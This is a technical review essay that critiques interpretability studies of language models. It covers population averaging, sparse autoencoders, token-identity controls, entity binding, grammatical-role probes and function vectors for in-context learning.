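Wu and colleagues plot the true-positive and false-positive rates for each layer, and describe the true-positive rates as high and the false-positive rates as low throughout. The regions for the three words were also distinct from one another. In the first version of the study, they also wrote that earlier layers were "more faithful" than later ones, and suggested that later layers do extra processing to tell contexts apart.

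True-positive rates from one short passage are coarse. If "cheese" occurs five times, the rate can only be 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent. Even a rate of 100 percent is compatible with a much lower long-run rate, since a region that detects only 55 percent of occurrences in the long run would still detect all five about one time in 20. A drop in the rate at one layer may come from a single missed word.

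The three regions also may not need to be distinct. A cheesecake is a kind of cake, so a state that tracked the food could reasonably recur at both words. The test would count this as a false positive for "cake". A region scores well for following the spelled word, and would score worse if it also responded to "gateau" or to "it" in "she cut it into slices".

### What a record of the token can explain

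Detection is trivial at layer 0, where the hidden state is the embedding, and part of the embedding can persist into later layers. Those layers may outweigh or cancel much of it, but if some coordinates stay close to their original values, population averaging will tend to select them.

A fading record of the token would also explain why earlier layers did better. Each layer adds material that depends on the rest of the text, so the part that is the same for every "cheese" becomes a smaller share of the whole. Wu and colleagues' explanation, that later layers separate contexts, predicts the same decline, so the decline doesn't show which explanation is right.

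Varied tokenization looks like a stronger test, because "Cheese" and " cheese" with a leading space have different embeddings. If one region covers both, the model seems to have recognized them as the same word. But a region can cover both even if the two states have nothing in common. Suppose that a method averages k vectors of length 1, all at right angles to one another. Then

squared distance from the average to each of the k vectors = 1 − 1/k

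squared distance from the average to any other such vector = 1 + 1/k

With two forms of a word, these squared distances are 0.5 and 1.5, so a ball with a squared radius of 0.5 would contain both forms and exclude every unrelated token. Real embeddings aren't exactly at right angles, but unrelated ones with thousands of coordinates often come close. Population averaging could thus learn an arbitrary pair such as "cheese" and "Tuesday" almost as easily as two spellings of "cheese".

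A better version would fit the region on some spellings and test it on a held-out one. At layer 0, the new spelling should be detectable only to the extent that its embedding already resembles those of the other spellings. If detection improved over the next few layers, the model would be making its representation of the new spelling more like those of the others.

A full test of whether a state tracks a concept would need two kinds of contrast. The first keeps the meaning and changes the token, as with "cheese" and its German translation "Käse". The second keeps the token and changes the meaning, as with cheese on a plate and "say cheese" before a photograph. A state that tracks the food should recur in the first case but not the second, and one that tracks only the token should do the reverse.

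### The same methods on untrained models

Another way to test how much a method's results depend on the token is to run the method on a model with randomized parameters. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this with sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open transformers, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one comparison, they replaced all the parameters, including the embeddings, with random numbers that matched the mean and variance of each original weight matrix. In another, they kept the learned embeddings and randomized everything else.

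The researchers trained SAEs on 100 million tokens for each version and sampled 100 features per SAE. A language model then described each feature based on text that activated it. To score the descriptions, the researchers marked tokens in further examples and asked the model which examples were marked correctly. In the larger models, SAEs from trained and randomized transformers got similar scores. The gap was wider in the smallest, but Llama-3-8B is closer in size to the largest.

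In another condition, Heap and colleagues kept the trained model but replaced the embedding with fresh random noise each time a token occurred, so that even two instances of "cheese" had nothing in common at the input. Scores fell almost to chance. High scores therefore required consistent token embeddings, but not anything the model had learned.

The features of trained and randomized models still differed in a way the scores didn't measure. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread over tokens. A feature that responds only to the token "cheese" has an entropy of 0 bits, while one that responds equally to "cheese", "cheddar", "mozzarella" and "brie" has 2 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models, but in randomized ones features mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Training therefore does seem to add states that cover more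 than a single token.

Heap and colleagues used this control on SAEs, but it would be easy to apply to population averaging too. Wu and colleagues compared trained and untrained networks only in their small RNN experiments. If they randomized Llama-3's weights and reran the "cheese" test, I would expect detection in the early layers to remain good, because a random network still gives the same token the same initial embedding. The difference between the trained and random curves would measure what the model had learned better than either curve alone.

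### One or two words away

Wu and colleagues use "memory" for the states one or two tokens after a word and "prediction" for those one or two tokens before it. In "She bought cheese yesterday", the state at "yesterday" would be a memory example for "cheese" and the state at "bought" would be a prediction example.

These are stronger tests because the token at the measured position isn't the target word. A state that recorded only the current token would be the same at "yesterday" in both "cheese yesterday" and "bread yesterday". In Llama-3, the difference can reach the state at "yesterday" only through attention to the earlier word.

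However, some words often occur together. If most instances of "cheese" in a passage follow "cream", a region fitted to the states before "cheese" may only detect "cream". Frequent words have the same problem, since "the" often follows "of". Layer 0 is a useful check because its embeddings contain nothing about the neighboring tokens, so any success there in a memory or prediction test must come from these regular pairings. Any further success at later layers comes from information the model has brought in from the context or worked out from it.

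Wu and colleagues observed that information about context appears in the later layers rather than the earlier ones, as one would expect from memory and prediction. This is the best evidence in the word experiments that the method detects more than the current token. A cleaner test would compare only states at the same token, such as "and" after "cheese" with "and" after "bread".

Prediction is also limited by how predictable the passage is. Many foods could complete "she opened the fridge and took out the", and no state can reliably contain a word that the model has no way to foresee. Prediction is easier when the test passage has the same theme as the training passage, because "cheese" is always a fairly good guess in a text about cheesecake.

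The researchers also compared how many coordinates each kind of state uses. The memory of "cheese" used far fewer than the word itself, and prediction used fewer still. These counts are hard to interpret because the tolerance can differ between kinds of state. The smaller count for prediction may mean that the model uses fewer coordinates for it, or only that a stricter tolerance gave fewer false alarms.

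### The 100 most frequent words

The extension to 100 words addresses the concern that "cheese" was a lucky choice. Wu and colleagues report that they could reliably detect a word's presence, memory and prediction, and they ran the same kind of test on T5, RWKV and Mamba. They plot the average over all 100 words, with error bars showing its standard error. These bars can be small even when results vary widely between words. With 100 words, a standard error of 0.02 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.2, so detection could work very well for some words and quite badly for others.

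Words with specific meanings were easier to detect than prepositions, perhaps because the method averages a word's hidden states across its occurrences. "Of" marks a portion in "a slice of cake", a name in "the city of Rome" and a cause in "died of hunger". Its most useful information is about the words on either side, so its hidden state should change a lot between occurrences. A strict tolerance will then keep few coordinates, while a looser one will also match other words. "Water" has several senses too, but it usually refers to the same substance.

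Word frequency could also explain some of the difference. The word "of" occurs far more often in a passage than most nouns do, and a single odd occurrence can shrink the subset or enlarge the radius. To separate meaning from frequency, one could fit every word on the same number of occurrences, say 20, and compare the rates again.

If prepositions do prove harder to detect under equal conditions, that is slight evidence against the idea that the method only reads off the token. "Of" has an embedding as fixed as that of "water", so a perfect record of the token would make both easy to detect. But a partly overwritten record could still produce the observed result if the context overwrites more of it at "of" than at "water".

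### Averages against sparse autoencoders

Wu and colleagues compared population averaging with a detector built from a ready-made SAE for Llama-3. They picked the SAE features most active at the target word, set activation thresholds on the training passage and applied those thresholds to the test passage. Population averaging did better overall.

That description is too generous, because the most active feature is not necessarily the best detector. Suppose one feature has an activation of 50 at every noun, while another has an activation of 5 at "cheese" and 0 elsewhere. The first is ten times more active at "cheese", but the second would detect the word without mistakes. The comparison was also uneven because population averaging could use up to 4,096 coordinates fitted to labeled examples of the word, while each SAE detector used the level of one feature.

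Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured how much this restriction matters. They trained detectors called linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of the hidden state's coordinates. These were nearly perfect, even on data unlike the training data. A detector that used a single SAE feature was much worse and couldn't even fit the training set. With about 20 features, it fitted the training set and did well on similar test data, but it still did worse than the linear probes on unfamiliar data. The researchers suspect that the SAE discards some relevant information, since a linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the hidden state also did worse than one trained on the original.

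The SAE probably did worse in the "cheese" test partly because the test used individual features. The SAE itself may also be partly responsible, as may the choice to test for a word rather than a concept. Neuronpedia, a public catalog of SAE features, lists one from Google's Gemma-2-2B with the description "melted, aged, sliced, shaved cheese". The feature is active on about one token in 820, and it makes the model more likely to write "cheese", but also "cheddar", "mozzarella", "Käse" and the cheese emoji. If it fires at "cheddar", a test for the word "cheese" counts that as an error, although a person looking for the concept might prefer this feature to a more accurate word detector.

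The most extensive comparison is *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which tested methods on two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from the descriptions of SAE features. Each concept had a training set of 144 examples. Half were positive examples, in which GPT-4o-mini wrote responses containing the concept, and the other half were ordinary responses that served as negative examples.

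Their test set also contained hard negatives, which used a word related to the concept in a different sense. This is the contrast missing from the cheesecake test. A detector that had learned only to react to a particular token would fail on them. Among the best detectors was difference-in-means, which is close to population averaging in spirit:

w = average state in positive examples − average state in negative examples

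The score of a new state h is its dot product with w, scaled to length 1. If the positive average is (1.0, 0.5) and the negative average is (0.2, 0.5), then w is (0.8, 0) before scaling. The second coordinate of w is zero because both groups have the same average there, whereas population averaging could make it nonzero.

*AxBench* judged SAEs "not competitive" at both detection and steering, which means changing the model's output by altering its states. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) defends SAEs against this verdict, but only on steering, so *AxBench* still supports the broad claim that a simple average of labeled examples can detect a concept better than an SAE feature. It doesn't validate Wu and colleagues' recipe, which has no negative average and adds a choice of coordinates and a radius. Its detection task is also easier than locating a concept, because each response gets the score of its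 highest-scoring token and a method only has to detect that the concept occurs somewhere in the response.

### How several tokens become one name

On their project page, Wu and colleagues list entities among the concepts for which they find recurring states, but their word tests cover common words rather than names of people or places. Names raise problems that a common word like "cheese" doesn't. Many names take several tokens, different people can share a first name, and the model may have no information about the person or place named.

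A decoder can first have a whole name available at the name's last token. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, found that models combine the pieces of a word at its last token, mostly in the early and middle layers. Models also did this when the researchers artificially split an ordinary word, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts", or introduced typos. When the researchers took the last-token state of a word with no vocabulary entry of its own and fed it to the model in place of an embedding, the model could treat it as the whole word.

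This is much stronger evidence that the state does more than record the token, compared with the varied spellings in the cheesecake test. The final piece "ts" carries almost no information about cats, so the state can only behave like "cats" if the model has combined the pieces.

*Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) trained linear probes to recover the current token and the ones before it from a single hidden state. At the last token of a name or a multi-token word, this information faded quickly in the early layers. It would have stayed recoverable if the hidden state had kept a copy of the embedding. The study then used this loss to search for implicit vocabulary items, scoring each stretch of text by how much harder its tokens became to recover between an early layer and a later one.

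With Wikipedia text, the method found 892 such sequences in Llama-3-8B. The study's lists for Llama models include "Chuck Liddell", a fighter whose name takes six tokens, and "of New South Wales". They also include "its population was", "may refer to:" and "Frank Lloyd" without the "Wright". Stock phrases evidently show similar erasure, and the method can get a unit's boundaries wrong. Erasure is therefore a sign that the model treats some tokens as a unit, but it isn't specific to names.

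These results support using the last token for population averaging. They also suggest testing names in a middle layer, after the model has combined the name's tokens. In the earliest layers, a region for "Chuck Liddell" might detect little more than the surname's last token.

### Names the model knows

Some states track whether a name is familiar rather than which entity it refers to. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They sorted the names by whether the model could answer correctly, then looked for SAE features that separated the two groups. Across all four types, they found some features that responded to known entities and others to unknown ones.

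This recurring state is unusual because it responds to both a famous film and a famous city, which share no token, meaning or grammatical category beyond being names. A record of tokens therefore can't explain it, but frequency in the training data might. Well-known names occur more often, so a feature that tracked how often a string appeared in training would look much like a feature that tracked knowledge about the thing named. The two can be distinguished only with names that are common but have little written about them, or rare but well documented.

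The researchers could make the chat model decline questions about known entities, or invent facts about unknown ones, by changing the features. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a related arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which features for being unable to answer are active by default and features for a known entity suppress them. The model answers when asked about Michael Jordan's sport, but replies that it doesn't know when asked about an invented "Michael Batkin".

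Familiarity with a name can also lead the model to answer wrongly. When the researchers asked it to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous one that he didn't write. They attribute this to the name, which was familiar enough to suppress the refusal even though the model couldn't recall the requested fact. A "known entity" state therefore shows that the model recognizes a name, but it is a poor guide to whether a particular answer will be right.

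### Keeping two entities apart

A text with two people in it creates a further problem. After reading "Alice lives in France. Bob lives in Thailand," a model needs to know more than that Alice, Bob, France and Thailand have occurred. It has to keep track of who lives where. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that models in the Pythia and LLaMA families do this by adding matching labels, which they call binding IDs:

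state at "Alice" ≈ vector for Alice + name label 1

state at "France" ≈ vector for France + place label 1

state at "Bob" ≈ vector for Bob + name label 2

state at "Thailand" ≈ vector for Thailand + place label 2

The labels are vectors too, and don't depend on the particular name or country. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the first and second name labels by averaging over many texts with different names. When they added this difference to the state at "Alice" and subtracted it from the state at "Bob", the model tended to place Alice in Thailand and Bob in France. They found this mechanism in every sufficiently large model they tested from the two families.

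*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studied nine models on ten tasks of this kind. Retrieval by position, which had explained the results for short lists, became unreliable for items in the middle as the number of entities grew. The models also retrieved entities in two other ways. Given "Ann loves pie" and asked who loves pie, a model could find Ann through the word "pie", to which it had bound her, or through a more direct pointer to "Ann".

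Binding affects what population averaging would pick up from a name. Suppose Alice herself contributes 1.0 to one coordinate, and the binding label adds 0.5 to a second coordinate when she comes first in the text and −0.5 when she comes second. If the training texts contain both orders, the method with a tolerance of 0.2 keeps the first coordinate and drops the second, so the region tracks Alice in either position. But if she comes first in every training text, the second coordinate is also constant and the method keeps it. The region then depends on her position and would miss her in a story that introduced Bob first.

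## Parts of speech and grammatical roles

In the sentence "The cheese was eaten by the mice", the word "cheese" is a noun (its part of speech), the subject (its grammatical role), and the patient, or the thing acted on (its semantic role). "Mice" is also a noun, but it is the agent, or the one that acts, rather than the subject. A hidden state that tracked nouns would therefore recur at both words, one that tracked subjects would recur only at "cheese", and one that tracked agents would recur only at "mice". Evidence that a model has one of these states doesn't show whether it has the other two.

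In a decoder like Llama-3, the state at "cheese" in "The cheese was eaten by the mice" can't determine the cheese's semantic role, because the sentence could still continue with "ruined the evening", which would make the cheese the cause. The state at "mice" can reflect what the mice did, because "was eaten by" comes earlier.

### A dictionary learned from *Emma*

Wu and colleagues' unsupervised method had learned a dictionary of 2,000 entries for each layer from Llama-3's hidden states on *Emma*. To look for parts of speech in these dictionaries, they used an automatic tagger to label the novel's words with the fine-grained Penn Treebank tags, which separate singular from plural nouns and include one for the comma. They then correlated every entry with every tag and plotted the best entry's correlation for each tag and layer.

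Some of these correlations were so strong that Wu and colleagues describe certain entries as "purely responsible" for a tag, such as the one for possessive nouns. The correlations peaked in earlier layers but persisted in later ones, and the researchers take this as a sign that the model retains syntactic information throughout.

They also plotted the entries that matched each token at the beginning of the novel. They report "similar activations for commas and adjectives in early layers", which separate later. This probably means that commas resemble other commas and adjectives resemble other adjectives. It could instead mean that commas resemble adjectives, in which case the early entries fail to distinguish two very different tags. The plotted text contains several of each, because the novel's first sentence calls its heroine "handsome, clever, and rich". The commas all start from the same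 embedding, so their early agreement is unremarkable. Agreement among the adjectives is more interesting because they are different tokens, but these three are also compliments in a single list, so a state that tracked praise would group them equally well.

The average best similarity at layer 10 was only about 0.5, so even an entry that occurred mainly at adjectives could fail to describe most of what the model represents at those words. The best correlations with the tags changed little when Wu and colleagues varied the dictionary size from 500 to 8,000 entries.

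### The best of 2,000 correlations

Picking the best of 2,000 entries for each tag produces some correlation even if no entry has anything to do with grammar. How much depends on how rare the tag is. Suppose that a text has 10,000 tokens, that an entry "occurs" wherever it is the best match, and that each entry occurs five times. (Wu and colleagues found that most entries were the best match about equally often.) When both the tag and the entry are rare,

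correlation ≈ shared tokens / √(tokens with the tag × tokens with the entry)

A tag that occurs only once must coincide with some entry, so its best correlation is 1/√(1 × 5), or about 0.45, whatever the entries track. A tag that occurs five times has a best correlation of at least 0.2. But if 1,300 of the tokens are singular nouns and all five tokens of some entry are among them, the correlation between that entry and the noun tag is only about 0.06. A coincidence with a rare tag can therefore produce a much higher correlation than an entry that occurs only at nouns.

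Chance contributes less for common tags if the correlations use graded similarity scores instead of best matches. Over 10,000 independent tokens, the highest correlation among 2,000 unrelated entries would typically be only about 0.03. It would rise from 0.030 with 500 entries to 0.038 with 8,000, so the stability that Wu and colleagues observed across dictionary sizes is not evidence against a chance effect.

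To estimate how much luck contributes, one could randomly shuffle the tags among the tokens, find the best entry for each tag again, and repeat this many times. Wu and colleagues don't report such a baseline. One could also choose the best entry on half of the novel and measure its correlation on the other half. Very strong correlations with common tags would probably pass both checks.

Neither check would rule out word identity as the explanation, though. The Penn Treebank set has no tag for possessive nouns, so Wu and colleagues presumably mean its tag for the possessive ending, which covers little besides "'s". An entry that recorded only this token would correlate almost perfectly with the tag. But "'s" can also be short for "is", as in "she's ready". If the entry occurred at the possessive "'s" but not at the verb, it would have to reflect more than the token.

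A fading record of the token would also explain the early peak. Wu and colleagues point out that the peak is consistent with earlier research, which found some grammatical categories in the lower layers of other models. The curves for large categories like nouns and adjectives are the most informative, because a record of one token can't cover thousands of different words.

### A control for word identity

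Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) ran a better-controlled test on the same model in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*. They used the GUM treebank, which has about 250,000 English tokens with reference tags, and converted Llama-3-8B's hidden states at layer 30 into SAE features. For each of 17 parts of speech, they trained a classifier to separate its words from all others. The classifiers did well for most tags. Punctuation and closed classes, such as determiners and pronouns, were the easiest, as expected for categories with few members.

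As a control, Bondielli and colleagues assigned each word form a random tag, so that "of" might always count as a verb and "cheese" as a pronoun. A classifier that had only memorized words would do as well on these tags as on the real ones. They conclude that memorization can't account for their results. The control doesn't rule out every explanation other than grammar, because a classifier might recognize an unfamiliar noun from an embedding that resembles those of other nouns.

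They found no one-to-one match between features and tags. To estimate how many features a tag needed, they ranked the features by their usefulness to the classifier and added them in that order until at least one of them was active on 95 percent of the tag's tokens. The number varied substantially between tags, and related tags shared some features. This counts against a single recurring state for each part of speech, but it is compatible with several narrower states, such as one for nouns that name people and another for nouns that name places. The test used only layer 30, so it supports the claim that part-of-speech information persists into late layers, but not that it peaks early.

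Models may also track categories broader than the usual parts of speech. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) used 10,000 sentences from the Brown Corpus to study features that are active on a large share of tokens. Single groups such as nouns or verbs poorly predicted when these features were active. A combined class of nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs did better. For many of the features in early layers, the combined class scored about 0.8, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These features seem to separate words that carry much of the meaning from words like "the" and "of".

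### Number, gender and tense across languages

Besides parts of speech and roles, grammatical concepts include properties such as plural number and past tense, which many languages mark on the form of a word. These properties make it possible to change the token and keep the concept, since "dogs", French "chiens" and Turkish "köpekler" are all plural but spelled differently.

In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for features that several languages share. They studied Llama-3-8B, whose training text was over 90 percent English, and Aya-23-8B, designed for 23 languages. For each sentence, they summed the hidden states of all its tokens at layer 16. They then trained a classifier for each language and concept, such as plural number in French, and identified the 32 SAE features that most influenced it.

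These sets overlapped by up to 50 percent across languages for the same concept. Overlap is the number of shared features divided by the number that appear in either set, so 50 percent between two languages means they share about 21 of their 32 features. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender.

Some overlap would arise if a few features influenced every classifier regardless of the concept, so Brinkmann and colleagues also compared different concepts. These shared 13.9 percent of their multilingual features on average. Singular number and masculine gender shared 40.6 percent, which they attribute to words that mark both, such as the French pronoun "il". Another problem is that they trained the SAEs on mostly English text. The SAEs may therefore have few features specific to Turkish, for example, and would then describe Turkish sentences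 with features that English uses too. Brinkmann and colleagues checked that the SAEs could reconstruct hidden states for other languages, but a good reconstruction from shared features doesn't show that the model has no separate ones.

Brinkmann and colleagues next removed every feature that was influential in at least two languages. In Llama-3, the classifiers' performance fell to 61 percent on average. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it almost as much, to 64 percent. The classifiers therefore depend on shared features. Because the classifiers are not part of the language model, the researchers also ran a more direct test, changing one feature at a time while a model translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This often changed the number, gender or tense of the translation without affecting the other two. For some concepts, changing a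 single feature was not enough, and sometimes the model produced nonsense.

*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) traces how number passes from a noun to a verb in Pythia-70m, a small model. One feature appears to mark plural subjects, such as "dogs" in "the dogs that the woman sees", and a feature in a later layer helps select a plural verb. Swapping the first feature's value between the singular and plural versions of a sentence greatly changed the second feature's activity. Number and grammatical role interact here because the main verb must agree with its subject, "dogs", even though "woman" is closer.

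### A shared direction rather than a shared region

In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues criticize using SAEs for this purpose. They cite Heap and colleagues' finding that SAEs produce interpretable features even in untrained models, and add that different training runs of an SAE can give different features. They instead search for a single direction in the hidden state that controls a grammatical choice.

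The method needs pairs of sentences, such as "The man near the cabinet", which calls for "is", and "The men near the cabinet", which calls for "are". If b is a hidden state from one sentence, s is the corresponding state from the other, and a is a direction of length 1, the method computes

new state = b + (s·a − b·a) a

For example, let b be (1.0, 0.3), s be (−1.0, 0.8) and a be the first axis. The new state is (−1.0, 0.3), which takes its first coordinate from s and its second from b. Training adjusts a until this replacement makes the model favor the verb form that fits the other sentence.

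Boguraev and colleagues applied the method to four models with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters. Their constructions covered singular and plural verbs, the gender of pronouns, and questions in which the object has moved to the front. The sentences came from 15 languages, though not every language has every construction. A direction learned in one language also worked in others, where its effect was larger than in the controls. In one control, the two possible continuations were the unrelated words "dog" and "run" instead of "is" and "are".

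Transfer was stronger between languages with similar grammar, so some languages share more than others. Boguraev and colleagues had expected more sharing in smaller models, which have fewer parameters for each language, but model size had no significant effect on its own. Since the sentences followed parallel templates, the method might have found translations of particular words rather than grammar. Boguraev and colleagues think this is unlikely, because the directions still worked when the possible continuations were different words.

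A shared direction is weaker evidence than a shared region, because English "men" and Italian "uomini" could lie far apart in hidden-state space and still differ from their singular forms in the same direction. Population averaging over plural nouns from both languages could then fail to find a useful region.

### Subjects, objects and word order

Signs that networks distinguish grammatical roles predate large language models. Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2016), in *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks*, studied a recurrent network trained on image captions, in which one part predicted the next word and another predicted the picture. They deleted single words, such as "black" from "the black dog is running", and measured how much the final hidden state changed. In the part that predicted pictures, deleting a noun had the largest effect, and the effect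 of deleting the same word depended on its grammatical function. The part that predicted words was relatively more sensitive to prepositions and determiners. Some individual units responded mainly to one syntactic category or function.

In English, word order makes such results hard to interpret, because the subject usually comes before the verb. *Prometheus Mind* (2026) computes a subject–object direction in the model Qwen3-4B from sentences like "Alice saw Bob" and "Carol saw Bob":

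direction = average(subject state − verb state) − average(object state − verb state)

If both averages cover the same sentences, the verb states cancel out, leaving the average subject state minus the average object state. In these examples the subject is always the first word and the object is always the third, so the direction may separate early words from later ones. Sentences that put the object before the subject, such as "It was Bob that Alice saw", would help distinguish role from position.

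### Who did what to whom

Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, tested semantic roles separately from syntax. They started from 94 sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author". For each, they wrote a passive version with the same meaning, "The author was saved by the lawyer", and an active version with the roles reversed, "The author saved the lawyer". They then compared the sentences' hidden states in BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon, which range from 110 million to 8 billion parameters. They took the hidden state at a special token that stands for the whole sentence in BERT, an encoder, and at the final full stop in the other three.

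In all four models, the original sentence was more similar to the version with reversed roles than to the passive version with the same meaning. Similarity ratings of such pairs by about 120 people showed the opposite pattern. Denning and colleagues had rescaled every coordinate beforehand, so the result was not due to a few coordinates with unusually large values. But the result only shows that syntax affects the state as a whole more than semantic roles do. A small subset of coordinates could still track the roles.

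To look for such a subset, Denning and colleagues wrote 1,200 sentences about giving, using 12 constructions. These ranged from "The man gave the woman the milk" to "It was the woman who the milk was given to by the man", and each also had a version in which the giver and the receiver swapped places. The researchers subtracted one sentence's hidden states from another's and trained a linear classifier on the differences to decide whether the two sentences had the same giver and receiver. They trained it on ten constructions and tested it on the other two.

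Accuracy was mostly below 60 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The best layer, in GPT-2, had a confidence interval of 59 to 67 percent. That layer's accuracy ranged from 32 to 99.5 percent depending on which constructions were in the test, so what the classifier learned did not generalize reliably to new constructions.

The design of the classification task may explain part of the difficulty. Suppose one coordinate is 1 when the man gives and −1 when the woman gives. Subtracting one sentence's value from the other's gives 0 if the giver is the same, and 2 or −2 if the givers differ, depending on which sentence comes first. A linear classifier can't separate 0 from both 2 and −2 with a single cutoff. If the order varied between pairs, even a perfect record of the giver would have been hard to detect. A classifier trained to identify the giver would avoid this problem.

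Denning and colleagues found clearer evidence in BERT's attention heads, the parallel units that perform the attention step. The best head's attention weights between the main words gave 79 percent accuracy. In this head, the verb attended more to the agent than to the patient in most constructions. BERT can therefore identify the roles, even though they have little influence on its state for the whole sentence. The comparison required words to attend to later ones, so it excluded the other three models. Those models might store the roles at the nouns, much as models label names to track who lives where, and a test at the final full stop could miss this.

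A later study, *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026), is more positive. It reports that the internal states of pretrained models cluster by semantic role, and that some feed-forward neurons respond selectively to roles such as agent or location. But one of its example sentences is "The dog took a long walk in the park", where only the dog could plausibly have taken the walk. If many of its sentences are like this, states that tracked animals and places rather than roles could produce similar clusters. Denning and colleagues avoided this problem by using sentences in which either person could be the agent.

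A state that convincingly tracks agents would recur at the same noun in different constructions and be absent when that noun is the patient. For a decoder, the noun also has to come late enough for its role to be clear. "Mice" is the agent in "The cat was chased by the mice" and the patient in "The cat chased the mice", but a state that only tracked a recent "by" would also distinguish these sentences. The test would therefore need sentences like "It was the cat that the mice chased", where "mice" is the agent and there is no "by".

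## Tasks, text types and story patterns

A task belongs to a whole prompt, unlike a part of speech or grammatical role, which belongs to a single word. In both "hot → cold, big → small, clean →" and "early → late, strong → weak, clean →", the task is to give the opposite of "clean", though the two prompts' examples have no words in common. In "big → large, fast → quick, clean →", the task is to give a synonym. A state for the task of finding opposites would recur at the last arrow of both antonym prompts and be absent from the synonym prompt. All three prompts end with "clean →", so a state that only recorded the latest tokens would be the same for all of them.

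Researchers call this ability in-context learning, because the model picks up the task from examples in the prompt while its weights stay the same.

### Function vectors step by step

Two groups reported states of this kind in 2023. Hendel, Geva and Globerson took the hidden state that a set of examples produced and inserted it into a new prompt (*In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*). Todd and colleagues built their vector from the outputs that selected attention heads add to the hidden state (*Function Vectors in Large Language Models*).

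Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, repeated Todd and colleagues' procedure on the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3.1. They began by running the model on many prompts for one task and averaging each head's output at the last token. They then broke the task by changing the example inputs, as in "house → cold, eagle → small, clean →", where no rule connects the words. Next, they replaced one head's output in the broken prompt with its average from the intact ones and measured

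effect of the head = P(right answer with the replacement) − P(right answer without it)

If the probability of "dirty" rises from 2 to 10 percent, for example, the head has an effect of 0.08. Opiełka and colleagues averaged these effects over prompts from ten datasets and kept the heads with the largest effects, 20 in the smaller model and 100 in the larger. The function vector for a task is the sum of those heads' average outputs on that task's intact prompts.

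To use the vector, a researcher adds it to the hidden state at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers. The prompt "fast:" doesn't specify a task, but with the antonym vector added, the model tends to answer "slow". On prompts without examples, Opiełka and colleagues report success rates of about 50 percent for the smaller model and 58 percent for the larger.

Like population averaging, the function-vector method averages over known occurrences, but it keeps attention heads that make the right answer more likely instead of coordinates that vary little. A function vector is only one contribution to the hidden state, so two prompts could have very similar function vectors but hidden states that are far apart.

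### Where the finding stands now

Later work has mostly confirmed that these vectors affect what a model does, but it has complicated the idea that each task has one compact state. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) reports that in-context learning collapses when researchers erase the outputs of the function-vector heads, and that the vector still works in new contexts and with new test words. The heads attend more to examples that make the task clear. In a prompt about plurals, "mouse → mice" is clearer than "sheep → sheep", which could equally well be an instruction to copy the word.

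Hendel and colleagues' version has a less complete effect. According to *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026), inserting a task vector partially recovers the behavior that the examples would have produced.

Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, studied two families of rules in three Pythia models and found that some candidate heads, called "writers", support the right answer, while others, called "cancellers", suppress it. Removing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and rule family. A small total effect can therefore be the sum of large opposing effects. A component can also be a canceller in one task and a writer in another.

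The choice of heads isn't unique either. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) ranks heads by how far their output on task prompts departs from their expected output on ordinary text, which avoids testing every head by replacement. On a language task, this ranking and the standard one agreed on only two of ten heads. Vectors from the new selection scored 0.37 and 0.40, depending on how the heads' outputs were combined, compared with 0.27 for the standard recipe. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) identifies another kind of task representation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, produced by heads mostly outside the top 20 function-vector heads. The model seems to carry information about the task in several places.

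### The same relation in another format

A state that tracks the relation "opposite of" should appear however the prompt asks for an opposite. Opiełka and colleagues tested this in 2025 for antonyms, categories (such as "table → furniture") and translation. They prompted the model in English, in another language, or with English multiple-choice questions that it had to answer with a letter.

Function vectors failed the test. They grouped by relation for open-ended prompts, even across languages, but the vectors for multiple-choice prompts formed one group regardless of the relation. This is understandable given the selection method. A correct answer to a multiple-choice question has to be a letter, so a head that carries the format affects the probability of the right answer.

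To find heads that track the relation alone, Opiełka and colleagues used representational similarity analysis, a technique from neuroscience. For each head, they computed the cosine similarity between its outputs for every pair of prompts. They then correlated these similarities with a list that had a 1 for each pair sharing a relation and a 0 for every other pair. A head scores well if its outputs for English antonym questions are more similar to its outputs for multiple-choice antonym questions than to its outputs for English category questions. They call the sum of the three best heads' outputs a concept vector.

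In the 70-billion-parameter model, concept vectors for the same relation had an average similarity of 0.8 across languages and 0.7 between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. The model answered 132 of 300 open-ended prompts wrongly, but the vectors could still match the right relation when it did. This suggests that the model can detect a relation and still fail to produce the right word.

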